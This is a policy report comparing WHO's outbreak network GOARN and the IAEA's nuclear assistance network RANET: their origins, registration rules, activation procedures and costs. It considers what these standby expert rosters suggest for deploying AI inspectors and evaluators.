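# Standing rosters of deployable experts: the outbreak and nuclear emergency networks, and what they suggest for AI inspectors and evaluators

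## What standby rosters of experts are and how the two networks began

A standby roster is a list, agreed in advance, of people, institutions or capabilities that an organisation may call on in an emergency. The rest of the time, they do other work. The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates, is an international roster for disease outbreaks. It draws epidemiologists, laboratory scientists and clinicians from health institutes, universities and aid organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the Response and Assistance Network (RANET) for nuclear and radiological emergencies. Governments use it to register the specialists and equipment they could lend to another country.

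Some radiological emergencies do not involve a reactor. In October 2010, a member of a Mexican RANET team inspected a caesium source, of a type that hospitals use to treat cancer, that had been recovered in San Pedro Sula, Honduras (IAEA, 2016). The IAEA's page on the *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* lists eight kinds of capability that a state can register, including searching for lost sources, estimating the dose a patient has received, and advising on a damaged nuclear plant.

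Besides keeping a roster, an organisation can get experts for a crisis in two ways. It can keep a permanent staff, who train together and can leave the same day, but someone must pay them through the quiet years, and no organisation can afford a specialist for every possible emergency. Or it can look for experts after the crisis begins. This costs nothing beforehand, but officials must then work out, during the emergency, who has the right skills, who will pay, who is liable for mistakes and who gives the orders.

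A roster settles some of those questions early and lets experts stay in jobs that keep their skills current. Its weakness is that those jobs take priority over deployment. The same emergency can create a need for experts abroad and keep them busy at home, which is known as simultaneous demand.

In practice organisations mix these methods. *Hot Spots in a Wired World* (Heymann, Rodier and colleagues, 2001) described WHO's arrangements twenty months after GOARN began. WHO had investigators in Geneva prepared to reach an outbreak within 24 hours, and 141 country offices with medical experts on staff. It turned to the network when its own assessment showed that an outbreak needed an international response, so the roster depended on WHO's permanent staff to call on it.

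### Registered, ready and sent

A roster's size depends on what one counts. The number registered is how many partners, teams or capabilities are on the list. The number ready is how many registered partners could send someone at once if a request came today, and the readiness rate is that number as a share of all registered partners. The number sent is how many deployments have been made. One deployment is one expert on one mission, so a person who goes on two missions is counted twice.

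These numbers can differ for different reasons. An institute may be on the list but unready because its one suitable virologist is ill, or because its director will not release her that month. A team may be ready but stay at home because nobody asked for it. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, no state requested assistance under the relevant treaty and the network played no part, according to the IAEA's manual for RANET (2018). So a low number of deployments may reflect weak supply or weak demand, and one cannot tell which from the length of the list.

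### The founding of GOARN

Controlling infectious disease has been one of WHO's core tasks since 1948. For half a century, it responded to outbreaks by calling on individual disease experts and its collaborating centres, the laboratories and institutes it had formally designated as partners. The resulting international operations were sometimes disorderly and poorly coordinated.

By the mid-1990s officials were also worried about how outbreaks were detected and reported. According to the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, and the US National Science and Technology Council both judged existing disease surveillance inadequate in 1995. Both found health systems seriously deficient in diagnosing infections and tracing how they spread. International rules at the time required states to report only three diseases (plague, cholera and yellow fever),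 and WHO could not respond to a suspected outbreak until the government concerned had officially notified it.

WHO began building a new system in 1997 and made it formal at a meeting in Geneva from 26 to 28 April 2000, where 121 representatives of 67 institutions agreed to found GOARN. They reasoned that outbreaks were too many and too scattered for any single organisation to have all the people and skills required, and that the politics of working in an affected country called for a partnership of national and international bodies. The participants chose WHO to coordinate the network and run its secretariat. A steering committee of about 20 partner representatives was to guide the network's development, and an interim committee worked on the rules until the permanent one took over in late 2001.

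Much of the early work aimed to make foreign helpers behave predictably. WHO's *Global Outbreak Alert & Response Network* page describes guiding principles and protocols for laboratory work, clinical management, research, communications, security and evacuation. Heymann and colleagues write that such rules, by setting a clear chain of command, also lower the risk that someone will collect samples of a lethal pathogen in the hectic conditions around an outbreak and later use them to cause harm.

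The network had an early test that October, when 120 professional staff from 22 partners in the network responded to an Ebola outbreak in Uganda. This is decent evidence that WHO could gather a large mixed team soon after the founding. It is weaker evidence that the network was the reason, because Heymann and colleagues wrote as WHO staff and gave no comparable figure for an earlier outbreak.

The founders enrolled institutions and networks rather than individuals. When a partner institution hears of a need, it decides whether it can help and, if so, nominates members of its own staff. The institution goes on paying and training its people, vouches for their competence, and can nominate a colleague when somebody retires or changes jobs, whereas a list of names soon goes out of date. The drawback is that an employer may refuse to release an expert who is willing to go.

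Because GOARN enrolled existing institutions, it also inherited their mix of skills. The partners brought plenty of epidemiologists, microbiologists and clinicians, but relatively few people who knew how to lead an international team or coordinate a whole response. GOARN's steering committee noticed the gap early, and the partners and WHO held a first course in outbreak leadership in 2005.

### From the Assistance Convention to RANET

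RANET grew out of the Assistance Convention, a treaty on mutual help in nuclear emergencies. In February 1982 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for a group of experts to study mutual help after nuclear accidents, and the agency published its nonbinding *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* in 1984. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 led states to adopt a binding treaty. According to the IAEA's summary of the Convention, it was adopted on 26 September 1986 and entered into force on 26 February 1987. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 131 parties, including WHO and three other international organisations.

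The roster originated in Article 2(4) of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). In the Centre for International Law's text, states "shall, within the limits of their capabilities" identify experts, equipment and materials that they could make available to others. They must notify the IAEA of these and of the terms, especially the financial ones, on which they would lend them. Article 2(3) imposes a much weaker duty on a state that receives a request for help. The state must promptly decide whether it is in a position to help and give its answer, but it may refuse.

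For years, the duty to notify had few formal arrangements to support it. Abel González, a director at the IAEA, told a meeting in 2003 that when states concluded the Convention, they had foreseen no formal mechanism for the parties to meet and agree on how to carry it out. The IAEA still helped countries, and by June 2001 it had coordinated 26 assistance missions. In September 2000 the agency's General Conference encouraged member states to strengthen their contribution to international emergency response, and the same year the IAEA secretariat set up the Emergency Response Network (ERNET). ERNET was planned as a network of qualified teams that could respond quickly and, in principle, within their own region.

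ERNET teams had to meet detailed capability requirements, take part in exercises and follow the IAEA's safety standards. According to the IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001), officials from the national bodies authorised to request, offer and accept nuclear emergency help supported the concept and thought the ERNET document among the best that the agency's emergency unit had recently produced. Before any team had applied to join, there was already one doubt about the regional plan, the problem of simultaneous demand. In a large emergency that crossed borders, neighbouring countries' teams would probably be fully occupied at home, and help would have to come from far away.

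Few states applied to join after the approval. The IAEA's *Report of the Second Meeting* (2003) records that no state had applied until very recently. By June 2003, Slovenia, Brazil and France had applied, with ten teams between them. For comparison, the Convention had 79 states as parties two years earlier. A working group under Stephen Solomon of Australia concluded that member states had not widely taken up the concept.

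The delegates' discussion gives some idea of why. They raised concerns about staff, equipment, training, legal issues and oversight, though they did not rank them. The working group wanted the entry criteria clarified so that teams that help only from home might be acceptable for some tasks. After the attacks of September 2001, the IAEA's emergency unit also had too many other demands on it to develop a long-term programme with the national authorities. Part of the reason is probably that officials could praise a demanding standard without committing the people and money that an application required.

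The 2003 meeting asked the IAEA to bring together the states most likely to be able to help and to work out what was keeping them away. The resulting meeting, in March 2004, drew up a new concept and a completely new draft of the network's manual. The new version relied on what states already had, which it called National Assistance Capabilities: the experts, equipment and materials that a state has registered as available. Under the current manual, these capabilities can be used at the scene or from their home offices, so teams that do not travel can still help.

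The IAEA later wrote that the national authorities accepted the draft in July 2005 as resolving the critical issues that had held back participation. The IAEA's *Report of the Third Meeting* (2005) records a slightly weaker endorsement. The delegates "took note" of the draft, though they also approved a wider strategy that included it and strongly encouraged states to join in 2006. The 2006 edition of the manual used a new name, Response Assistance Network, and the 2010 edition changed this to Response and Assistance Network. According to the IAEA, the first states to register were Finland, Mexico, Sri Lanka and the United States.

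Press reports often give an earlier founding date for RANET. Aletihad's *UAE joins International Atomic Energy Agency Response and Assistance Network* (2024), for example, says it was established in 2000 and that 43 countries have registered since. That date is right only if ERNET counts as the same network. Almost no countries joined in the first three years, and the growth came after the redesign, which a single total for 24 years hides. The redesign probably helped, but the number of states in the Convention also rose by more than half after 2001, which may explain some of the growth. The 43 countries are still only about a third of the states that now have a duty to notify the IAEA of what they could lend, although some of the others may have little to offer.

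### The question for AI

Governments might one day agree to limit or halt some kinds of AI training. They would then need AI inspectors and evaluators at short notice, perhaps within days. Inspectors would check on behalf of others whether a developer or data centre was following the agreed rule, and evaluators would test what a model can do and how it behaves. Organisations that evaluate models already exist, but a sudden agreement could require far more people than they can spare. Could a standby roster modelled on GOARN or RANET supply them?

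Both networks provide assistance to hosts that want it, which limits them as a model for inspection, where others want to check a host that may have something to hide. GOARN's missions go where the affected country has requested or invited them. Under the Assistance Convention, the state that asked for help directs and supervises the work on its territory, unless the parties agree otherwise, and it can request an end to the assistance at any time. The helpers must protect confidential information, use it only for the assistance, and try to coordinate with the host before telling the public anything. An inspector working on those terms would be of little use, since the party under suspicion would decide where she went, when she left and, to a large extent, what anyone heard about it. Some AI work would still count as assistance, as when a government asks for outside evaluators because a model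 in its own country has behaved dangerously. GOARN and RANET are close precedents for that work. For inspection, they can show how to find experts, keep them ready and move them, but the authority to enter has to come from somewhere else.

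## Registration rules: who joins each network and what joining commits them to

GOARN enrols institutions and RANET enrols states, which explains most of the differences between their joining rules. A university can join GOARN with little more than a letter. To register in RANET, a government has to work out what it could lend, describe it on a standard form and send the form through diplomatic channels.

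The main evidence for these rules is two manuals. The IAEA's current RANET manual took effect on 1 August 2018, and WHO's October 2023 policy page on GOARN refers readers to version 3.5 of the network's operations manual. The manuals are good evidence of what the organisers intended and what members agreed to, but weak evidence of what happens in practice. For instance, under the RANET manual every expert a state might send should have a valid passport, but it would take a survey or an exercise to find out how many do.

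### Joining GOARN

Under the operations manual, an applicant must be a not-for-profit organisation with the capacity to help in an outbreak. It sends a letter of interest, and the network's manager usually decides within a day to a week. The new partner institution then fills in a profile on the Knowledge Platform, the network's online system. It also names focal points, typically two to five, who receive WHO's requests for assistance and put forward experts.

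According to GOARN's website, however, the steering committee approves new members. Perhaps the committee holds the formal power and leaves ordinary applications to the manager. Most committee members represent partner institutions, so if the committee did examine each application, existing partners would have a real say in who joins.

The manager decides within a week, which is long enough to confirm that an applicant is not-for-profit and works in a relevant field, but hardly long enough to test whether its epidemiologists would cope in a remote district without a laboratory. Light screening is defensible at this stage because joining does not deploy anyone. The more important choice comes later, when the partner nominates someone for a specific outbreak. But because the screening is light, the number of partners is a poor guide to the quality of their experts.

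The rules admit a wide range of organisations. GOARN's partner list, as archived in May 2020, includes the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, Aix-Marseille University, the aid organisation Amref Health Africa, and a research institute of Thailand's armed forces. It also includes the United Kingdom's Animal and Plant Health Agency, which is relevant because many human outbreaks start with an animal infection.

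Because some members are themselves networks, the manual distinguishes between partners, network hubs and hub members. An ordinary partner deals with GOARN directly, while a hub links its own member institutions, the hub members, to GOARN. The arrangement would suit a body such as the African Field Epidemiology Network, based in Uganda, which is on the 2020 list. WHO can reach many small institutions through one contact, but a request then has to go through the hub before it reaches an expert.

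Under this procedure, the partners keep the names of their experts, and WHO has no central list of people it has already cleared for deployment. To find out how many French-speaking virologists are free this month, it has to send out a request and see who offers. Any checks on individuals therefore happen only after the emergency has begun. That delay could be more serious for AI inspectors, since a developer would probably insist on vetting anyone who would see its unreleased models.

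### Registering in RANET

Only a state's Competent Authority can register its capabilities, so the office that fills in the form is also the one that will answer when the IAEA calls. The RANET form has three parts:

- Part A identifies the state, the Competent Authority and a coordinator, who keeps the capabilities ready and stays in touch with the IAEA.
- Part B covers the capabilities themselves, with the expertise and equipment behind each one.
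- Part C is for the signature, by which the state agrees to follow the network's requirements and to pay for keeping its capabilities ready.

The authority must also list the contributing organisations and their contact details. The form has a space for the coordinator's name but none for those of individual experts, so the IAEA, like WHO, relies on others to know who the experts are.

The application goes to the IAEA through the foreign ministry or the state's permanent mission in Vienna. The IAEA encourages the authority to send an advance copy straight to its emergency centre. Staff there check the application against the manual's specifications and ask for anything that is missing. If they cannot register a capability, they write to the authority explaining why. Completing the process also meets a state's duty to notify under the Assistance Convention, as the IAEA (2023) noted when Italy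 joined. States outside the Convention may register too.

The manual divides assistance into eight functional areas:

- assessment and advice for nuclear installations;
- search for and recovery of radioactive sources;
- radiation surveys;
- sampling and analysis;
- radiological assessment and advice;
- decontamination;
- medical support;
- dose assessment.

The form breaks these down into 46 capabilities, which range from searching for a lost source by aircraft to giving psychological support.

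For each capability, the state marks whether it is offering a Field Assistance Team, which travels to the scene, External Based Support, which works from offices and laboratories at home, or both. The work often determines the choice. Somebody has to walk through a scrapyard to find a lost radioactive source, so for that area the field team is primary and support from home is optional. Estimating a person's radiation dose by analyzing the electronic chips or buttons they were carrying requires an established laboratory, so a field team might at most collect the samples and send them home.

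Five of the 46 capabilities have an extra box for teams that can work where someone may have caused the emergency deliberately. For radiation surveys, such a team needs experience of radiation safety and control at a crime scene. This is the closest RANET comes to investigation, and even here the team would be assisting a government that had asked for help.

States can use the same form to register equipment they could give, lend or sell, including pumps, lead shielding and boric acid, which helps control a nuclear chain reaction. The emphasis on equipment is much stronger than in GOARN, whose partners mainly supply people.

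The IAEA has changed the list of capabilities with experience. In 2013 it added a functional area for on-site advice at a damaged nuclear installation, after the Fukushima Daiichi accident led it to reconsider the network. The 2018 edition added the mapping of radiation measurements, after an exercise in 2013 and a questionnaire to members in 2016 showed a need for new capabilities. The list for a roster of AI evaluators would presumably need revision far more often than every five years, because the skills needed to test AI models change as the models do.

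### Reactor design advice as an example

The capability coded NAA-1 is advice on the design of nuclear power reactors. If a reactor lost its normal cooling, for example, the government might want outside engineers to judge what the remaining systems can do. A state that has registered NAA-1 has said that it may be able to supply them. The manual describes each capability under four headings.

The functions are to assess the known condition of the plant and advise on how the accident may develop, which systems could still work, and what design options exist for regaining control. The expertise covers reactor and plant design, reactor physics, electrical systems, instrumentation and control, cooling, thermohydraulics (how heat and fluids move through the plant), material behaviour, and chemistry. Engineers who work from home may also be able to model an accident in the reactor core. The resources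 are modelling software and plant information such as technical drawings, piping diagrams, design calculations and the safety analysis report. The products are the assessments and advice the requesting state should receive.

The form also has eight boxes for reactor types, including pressurised water, boiling water, gas-cooled and fast breeder reactors, and the state ticks the ones its experts know. Without this information, the IAEA might alert a team whose experience is with a different type of reactor.

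Because NAA-1 covers a range of disciplines, it normally describes a group of people. Counting registered capabilities therefore does not give the number of experts, and the form does not show how many engineers a state has for each capability it ticks. One state might have a department of fifty and another six people, two of whom are close to retirement.

The technical standard is also looser than its detail suggests. The team must have "sufficient competence and experience" in the listed areas, but the entry sets no minimum number of staff or years of practice, and no time limit for becoming available. The manual does give minimum equipment specifications for some other capabilities. The looser standard for expertise is probably unavoidable, since a detector's sensitivity is much easier to specify than a reactor engineer's judgement. AI evaluation would have the same difficulty, because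 an organiser could specify the computing power and software a team must have, but would find it harder to define how skilled the team must be at discovering what an unfamiliar model can do.

NAA-1 also depends on the host. The advisers would have to get much of their information from the affected plant or its designer, and their expertise would be of little use without the drawings and current readings. An equivalent entry for AI would have to include the access that evaluators need, for instance to the model and its training records.

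### Keeping people and equipment ready

The manual sets separate requirements for people who may travel. The organisation that supplies them must make sure they are fit for duty, have medical approval for field work, and hold valid passports and current immunisations. Any travel orders that the national authorities require must be approved in advance. The organisation also keeps a record of each person's blood type, allergies, languages and past radiation doses.

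Each person also signs a statement that they are willing to respond. This at least shows that someone asked the experts before their government offered them to other countries. The statement is general, though, and someone who signed it when there was no emergency may be unwilling to go to a particular reactor accident.

The organisation should keep a recall list with telephone numbers, and written procedures for travel, insurance and shipping equipment. If the emergency has destroyed local infrastructure, the team should bring food and water for the first 72 hours. The IAEA also encourages field teams to obtain an ATA Carnet, a customs document that lets them temporarily bring equipment into any of 86 countries and territories without paying import duties. Because none of this is specific to radiation, a standby pool for AI could copy most of it, but would have to add rules for carrying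 secure computers across borders.

Unlike GOARN, RANET accepts contributions from private companies. The Competent Authority must certify that a company's resources are suitable before registering them, and must keep the certification current. Many of the people who can test advanced AI models work for companies, and a not-for-profit rule like GOARN's would exclude their employers from an AI roster. But a government needs enough expertise of its own to judge a company's experts, and the manual leaves the method of certification to the government.

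One country's registration can cover several organisations. Gulf Today reported in March 2024 that the United Arab Emirates had registered capabilities from Nawah Energy Company, the Abu Dhabi Quality and Conformity Council, two hospitals and the country's nuclear regulator. These capabilities fall in five of the eight functional areas.

### Who checks the capabilities

After registration, a state must review the availability of its capabilities and update its entry at least every two years, or sooner if the capabilities change significantly. The IAEA asks for confirmation on the same cycle. Two years is a long interval for a list of people. A laboratory could lose its only specialist a month after an update, and the database would still show the capability for almost two more years unless the coordinator reported the loss.

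The state reports these updates itself, but it can ask the IAEA for a review. An IAEA team, sometimes with experts from other registered states, then assesses whether the capability can perform as described. The reviewers may watch it during an exercise or a real mission, or make a special visit. A state can also ask for a visit shortly before it registers. If the reviewers find that a registered capability may fall short of a suitable level, the IAEA decertifies it and recommends remedies. The state must pay for the remedies and can regain certification once it has carried them out.

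The review that leads to decertification, a serious sanction on paper, takes place at the request of the state under review, which must also endorse the team members. A state that expects to fail can avoid a review by not requesting one. The IAEA has other ways to learn about weaknesses, such as watching national exercises and talking to coordinators, so it may still know about problems in a capability it hasn't reviewed. Still, the states most likely to volunteer are probably those that are already confident, so a record of good reviews would be weak evidence about the rest.

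Under this voluntary system, registration by itself is weaker evidence of a country's capabilities than public statements about joining may suggest, because the IAEA can accept a capability by checking a form against the specifications. Christer Viktorsson, who headed the Emirati regulator, said that registration pointed to the confidence of the IAEA and its member states in the country's capabilities. There was some basis for that confidence, since the country had hosted a large international exercise in 2021.

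WHO uses a stricter method for its Emergency Medical Teams, groups of health workers who travel to treat patients in an emergency. Its internal manual covers them separately from GOARN. WHO verifies each team against minimum standards before listing it, so a government that needs a field hospital can choose from teams already checked. The method suits a team that arrives as a unit and does much the same work each time. It would be harder to apply to GOARN, where a partner may send a single epidemiologist to join a group of strangers. Some AI inspectors might resemble the medical teams, such as a group that always counts and identifies the chips in a data centre. Evaluators whose task depends on the model they are evaluating would be more like the epidemiologist.

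### How many have joined

GOARN's membership has grown several-fold since the founding meeting. WHO's policy page of October 2023 puts it at over 270 institutions and networks, and GOARN's website now puts it at over 310. A GOARN presentation with figures up to 2024 gives about 310. Some of the apparent growth since 2023 may be because the policy page was already out of date. The total counts each network as one member, however many institutions belong to it, so it does not show how many organisations a request could reach.

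RANET is much smaller and has grown from its first four states. Denmark became the 30th member in 2016 and Italy the 41st in November 2023. By March 2024 it had 43 members.

Brazil took unusually long to join the network. It had applied to ERNET by June 2003 but registered in RANET only after September 2020, as the 36th member. The IAEA's announcement of the registration does not explain the delay, but the delay suggests that early interest from a government's experts is a poor predictor of when the government will sign.

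RANET members differ widely in what they offer, but the membership total counts a state that registers one capability the same as a state that registers all 46. Members are also unevenly spread. Of the 41 that the IAEA named in November 2023, 23 were European, not counting Türkiye, and only Egypt and Nigeria were African. Kilian Smith, the IAEA officer for RANET, has described having capabilities in every region as key to timely help. By that standard, coverage in Africa was still sparse, although laboratories elsewhere could analyse samples or advise remotely.

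### What joining does not commit them to

Neither network can order its members to help. Under the RANET manual, registration "does not automatically obligate the registered State to provide assistance". When a request arrives, the Competent Authority decides whether its people are available, and the State's only duty is to answer promptly, as the Convention requires. A GOARN partner with nobody to spare may choose not to offer anyone. Even a willing employer may hesitate, because a typical deployment lasts four to eight weeks.

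A state that joins RANET must maintain the capabilities it has registered, at its own expense, and tell the IAEA about any changes. It promises to keep those capabilities ready, but not to send them. Russia and Ukraine were both on the IAEA's list in November 2023, while they were at war, so registration is little indication of whom a state would help.

A state can also help without registering. If no registered capability fits a request, the IAEA may approach states that have shown the right skills in an exercise or an earlier emergency. Registration mainly saves time, because the IAEA already knows what the state has and whom to call.

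| | GOARN | RANET |
|---|---|---|
| Unit registered | A not-for-profit institution or network | A state's experts, equipment and materials |
| Gatekeeper | Usually the network's manager; formally, perhaps, the steering committee | The state's Competent Authority, then the IAEA |
| Technical standard | General capacity to help in an outbreak | Written specifications for each of 46 capabilities |
| Quality check | Mainly the partner's own judgement of its staff | Check of the application, two-yearly update, and a review if the state asks for one |
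| Duty to respond | None | None from registration; the Convention requires a prompt answer |
| Current membership | Over 310 institutions and networks | 43 countries (March 2024) |

A government may pay to keep a team ready for other countries, rather than wait to be asked, because its experts want to learn and to show their skills at home. Rodrigo Bonifácio, who coordinates Brazil's capabilities, told the IAEA that his colleagues learn from the new challenges they face when giving assistance. He also called membership a rare opportunity to show their expertise to domestic stakeholders, whom they would like to be more accepting of nuclear power. Registration alone can serve that second purpose, at least in part, while the wish to learn is also a reason to go on missions.

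A binding duty to send experts would make the list more informative, because states would register only what they were prepared to send. It would probably also make the list shorter. ERNET's early failure is some evidence for this, though not very direct, since legal issues were only one of the delegates' concerns. A duty would not solve the problem of simultaneous demand. As a compromise, an AI roster might ask each member to guarantee a few people for fixed periods and list everyone else as possibly available. Neither network's joining rules include such a guarantee, so they offer no evidence on how many members would accept one.

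## Activation rules: how a request for help becomes a deployed team

Joining either network does not oblige anyone to deploy, so the parties have to agree on each deployment separately. GOARN does this by recruiting individuals, and RANET by an agreement between states.

In GOARN, "request for assistance" can mean the request that national health authorities make to WHO or the one that WHO then sends to the network's partners. The second comes from WHO's Operational Support Team, the staff in Geneva who run the network day to day. But in May 2018, WHO called on the partners before the government had formally asked for anyone.

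### The Ebola call of May 2018

On 3 May 2018, health officials in Equateur, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, reported 21 cases of fever with signs of bleeding, including 17 people who had died in the community. The national health ministry notified WHO's country office of an Ebola outbreak on 8 May, according to WHO (2018), and GOARN sent its partners an alert the same day.

An alert warns partners about an event but does not yet ask them for people. Loi (2025), GOARN's operations manager, describes it in *IOA Network Session* as the outcome of a risk assessment. In Loi's account, the national authorities then request help, partners make offers, and deployment follows.

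The call for experts followed on 11 May, and GOARN's operations manual reproduces it as an example. WHO rated the risk as high within the country, moderate in the region and low globally. Responders were setting up an operations centre in Bikoro, the affected health zone, and preparing to vaccinate people who had been in contact with patients. WHO labelled the message a preliminary call for support. "Pending a formal request for assistance", WHO asked partners to identify experts the country might want and candidates to send their CVs. The Operational Support Team would tell partners if the Congolese ministry asked for help.

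The early call let focal points start the slow job of asking around their institutes while WHO's incident managers were still working out what the response needed. The Congolese government could still decline every candidate. But the partners had to look for people for a mission that might never take place. If WHO made many such calls and few led to missions, focal points would probably put less effort into answering them.

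By 2 June there were 53 confirmed, probable or suspected cases, and 25 people had died. WHO's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* lists Guinea, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany as having provided technical expertise through GOARN. So experts did go, but the list doesn't show how much time the early call saved.

An organiser of AI inspectors could easily copy this step by asking employers who is free while governments are still negotiating access to a data centre.

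### From offer to departure in GOARN

WHO sends every focal point in the network a request describing the expertise needed, according to its October 2023 policy page, *GOARN*. Each focal point passes the request on to colleagues and looks for someone with the right skills and languages who can stay long enough. The offer and the candidate's CV then go onto the Knowledge Platform.

WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018) sets out the terms for candidates. WHO accepts offers only through the platform, and people who lack an essential requirement, such as a language, should not apply. Experts may submit their own offers only if they belong to a partner institution.

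The Operational Support Team screens the offers, and a technical review follows. The WHO country office and the national authorities must then clear the candidate. In Loi's more recent outline, the national authorities select the expert themselves. This rule makes sense for an outbreak, because the host usually wants the best epidemiologist it can get. In an inspection, a host with something to hide could use the same rule to pick the least experienced candidate.

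WHO sends confirmation only to the people selected, so an employer may keep its nominee free for a post that has already gone to someone else.

Before leaving, the successful candidate has a medical check-up with her own doctor, signs a WHO consultant's contract and completes online training for the mission. She must also take two online security courses before the United Nations security department will clear her travel. The security courses do not depend on the particular outbreak, so a partner could easily save time by having its most likely candidates take them in advance.

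In the field, the expert works on the WHO team, under the health ministry's leadership, and reports to the WHO country office. The office's procedures take precedence over her employer's. To publish a paper about the work, she needs clearance from the incident management team in the country, WHO headquarters and the Operational Support Team.

After the mission, the expert writes a report and may take part in a debriefing. The incident manager in the country, or a delegate, has to clear the report before she sends it to Geneva. An expert who thought the response had gone badly would need approval from the person who ran it. This may be tolerable for an outbreak team, whose main product is its work on the ground. For AI evaluators, the report is the main product, and a similar rule would give readers good reason to doubt it.

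### From request to offer in RANET

A state's Competent Authority, or its permanent mission in Vienna, sends the request to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, where staff can answer at any hour. The IAEA prefers to receive requests through a form on its protected website, with fax as the second choice and telephone as the third. The state gives the place and time of the emergency and names the organisation in charge. It also ticks the kinds of help it wants, using the same codes as the registration form, and marks whether the experts should travel or work remotely.

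The shared codes make matching quick if the state knows what it needs. A government that has just discovered several people with radiation burns may not know. In that case the IAEA can first send an assessment mission to judge the situation, give immediate advice and recommend which capabilities to call on.

At the centre, an Emergency Response Manager checks that the emergency is nuclear or radiological and appoints an Assistance Officer to coordinate the case. The officer searches the database for suitable capabilities and alerts the National Warning Points of the states that have them. Each warning point, a contact the IAEA can reach day or night, passes the alert to the Competent Authority, which sends an offer if its people are free.

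WHO sends a request for help to all its partners, but the IAEA shares one only with states that have registered the relevant capability or that the requesting state has named. This protects a government that doesn't want the whole network to know it has lost a radioactive source. It also makes it more important to keep the database current, because a state with the right experts but an outdated entry might never hear of the request.

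An offer is much more specific than a registration. In the manual's fictional example, "State C" offers a named team of six with its equipment. The team can be ready in 24 hours and stay for seven days, and State C asks only for transport from the airport. The requesting state and the Assistance Officer then work out which offers to accept.

### What the Assistance Action Plan settles

Before a team leaves, the requesting state, the assisting states and the IAEA sign an Assistance Action Plan, which sets the tasks, costs and legal terms of the mission. If another international organisation is helping, it signs too. The Assistance Officer drafts the plan with all of them. Assisting states may put their teams on standby in the meantime, but the IAEA asks them to activate the teams only after the requesting state has accepted the plan.

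The manual includes a complete sample, in which radioactive contamination has overexposed members of the public in "State E". Three states send field teams, 15 people in all, and a fourth supports them from its own laboratories. The plan gives each activity a date, from measuring the ground to the exit meeting. It also settles several matters that could otherwise delay the mission or cut it short:

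- **Access.** State E provides access to the premises the team needs and arranges interviews with workers, first responders and patients.
- **Immunities.** State E grants the privileges and immunities in an IAEA agreement of 1959 to the agency, its officials and its experts. It must also protect the team and help its people and equipment to enter and leave the country.
- **Confidentiality.** The parties treat what they learn as classified until all of them agree to release it, though each may describe its own role. Team members give no interviews without State E's agreement.
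- **Costs.** The plan records what the IAEA will pay, which help is free, and which assisting state wants its money back.
- **Termination.** State E or any assisting party can ask to end the assistance at any time, after consultation and in writing. The IAEA can also end the mission if conditions are unsafe or State E fails to comply with the plan.

The sample provides for less access than the manual's own instructions do. Under the instructions, the requesting state should grant "unfettered access to all persons, locations, facilities and information" necessary for the plan. The sample provides only for "access to required facilities/premises", and the parties could disagree about which premises the team requires.

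If State E locked a building, the IAEA's remedy would be to withdraw the mission. State E therefore has a reason to cooperate, because it would lose help it had asked for. A developer trying to hide a prohibited training run would want the inspectors to leave, so an inspection agreement would need some other penalty for refusing access.

The reporting rules also favour the host. The mission leader has a week after the work ends to write a first report, and the IAEA has 60 days to produce a final one. Both reports go to the parties. The IAEA may show the final report to other RANET members in confidence, or publish a version of it, but only if the parties consent.

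Some help can begin before the parties sign a plan. The IAEA requires no plan for information or simple advice, but it does require one for detailed assessments, even when the experts don't travel. The manual doesn't list assessment missions among the work that needs a plan, so a mission could presumably leave while the parties were still negotiating.

### Who has to agree

The table counts the decisions at which someone could say no, for one expert in GOARN and for one team from one assisting state in RANET.

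| Who decides | GOARN | RANET |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | Asks WHO for help; clears or selects the expert | Asks the IAEA for help; accepts the offer; signs the plan |
| Coordinating agency | Calls on partners; screens the offers; reviews them technically; clears the candidate through its country office | Confirms that the emergency is nuclear or radiological; signs the plan |
| Lender | The employer releases the expert | The Competent Authority makes an offer; the state signs the plan |
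| Expert | Agrees to go | Has signed a general statement of willingness |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The equal totals are partly a coincidence, since the steps could be divided more finely. Counting GOARN's medical check-up and security clearance would add two steps. In RANET, the assisting state may also need its foreign ministry's approval. In the sample plan, a foreign ministry official signs for one of the four assisting states.

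As a mission gets larger, the number of approvals grows differently in the two networks. GOARN selects people one at a time, so six experts from six institutions need six employers to release them. A RANET team of six can deploy with one offer and one signature from its government. But each further state must make its own offer and sign the plan. The sample plan, with four assisting states, needs six signatures. The parties must also coordinate any later change with everyone who signed. For an AI roster, this favours borrowing whole teams from a few institutions when the work needs a group, as long as those institutions can spare them.

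An employer or state that refuses to lend experts rarely stops a mission. If an employer will not release its virologist, WHO can take the next candidate, and if one state withdraws its offer, the others can still send their experts under a revised plan. The host government has much more power, because in either network it can prevent a mission by not requesting one, and it can reject anyone the network finds.

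WHO and the IAEA can also stop a mission, and a staff shortage at either agency could delay every request it is handling. In RANET, one Assistance Officer or a small team matches the request, collects the offers and drafts the plan. The manual gives no figure for how many requests the centre could handle at the same time.

Both agencies can avoid the host's veto when they need experts for their own work. WHO sometimes borrows GOARN experts for its headquarters in Geneva, where the incident manager or a department director approves the posting. These postings normally last up to 60 days and can exceptionally be extended to 90 days in any 180. The IAEA can call on registered capabilities to help it assess an emergency and predict how it will develop. An AI roster could use the same arrangement for models whose weights are public, because evaluators can download and test them without permission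 to enter anyone's premises.

### Who pays and who carries the risk

Under GOARN's standard financial terms, WHO pays for the expert's economy flights and other necessary travel and gives her a living allowance for accommodation, food and local transport, but pays her no salary. Her consultant contract has a nominal value of one US dollar and exists mainly to give her health and security cover. Her employer continues to pay her salary and benefits and maintains her usual insurance.

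Because everyone knows these terms beforehand, nobody has to negotiate a fee during an outbreak. But the employer loses a specialist for a month or more and may have to find someone to do her work. A public health institute can regard that as part of its job, but an AI company might not, particularly if the mission was to examine a competitor's model. The competitor might also not want the company's staff there.

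WHO pays $1.30 a day for the basic insurance it provides. Under the 2018 terms, this covers up to $50,000 in medical expenses for each accident or emergency illness, including up to $10,000 for evacuation. It also pays a lump sum of about $437,000 for accidental death and compensates for permanent disability caused by an accident or illness. It does not cover death from illness or illnesses that are not emergencies, but experts can buy cover for both at $3.21 a day.

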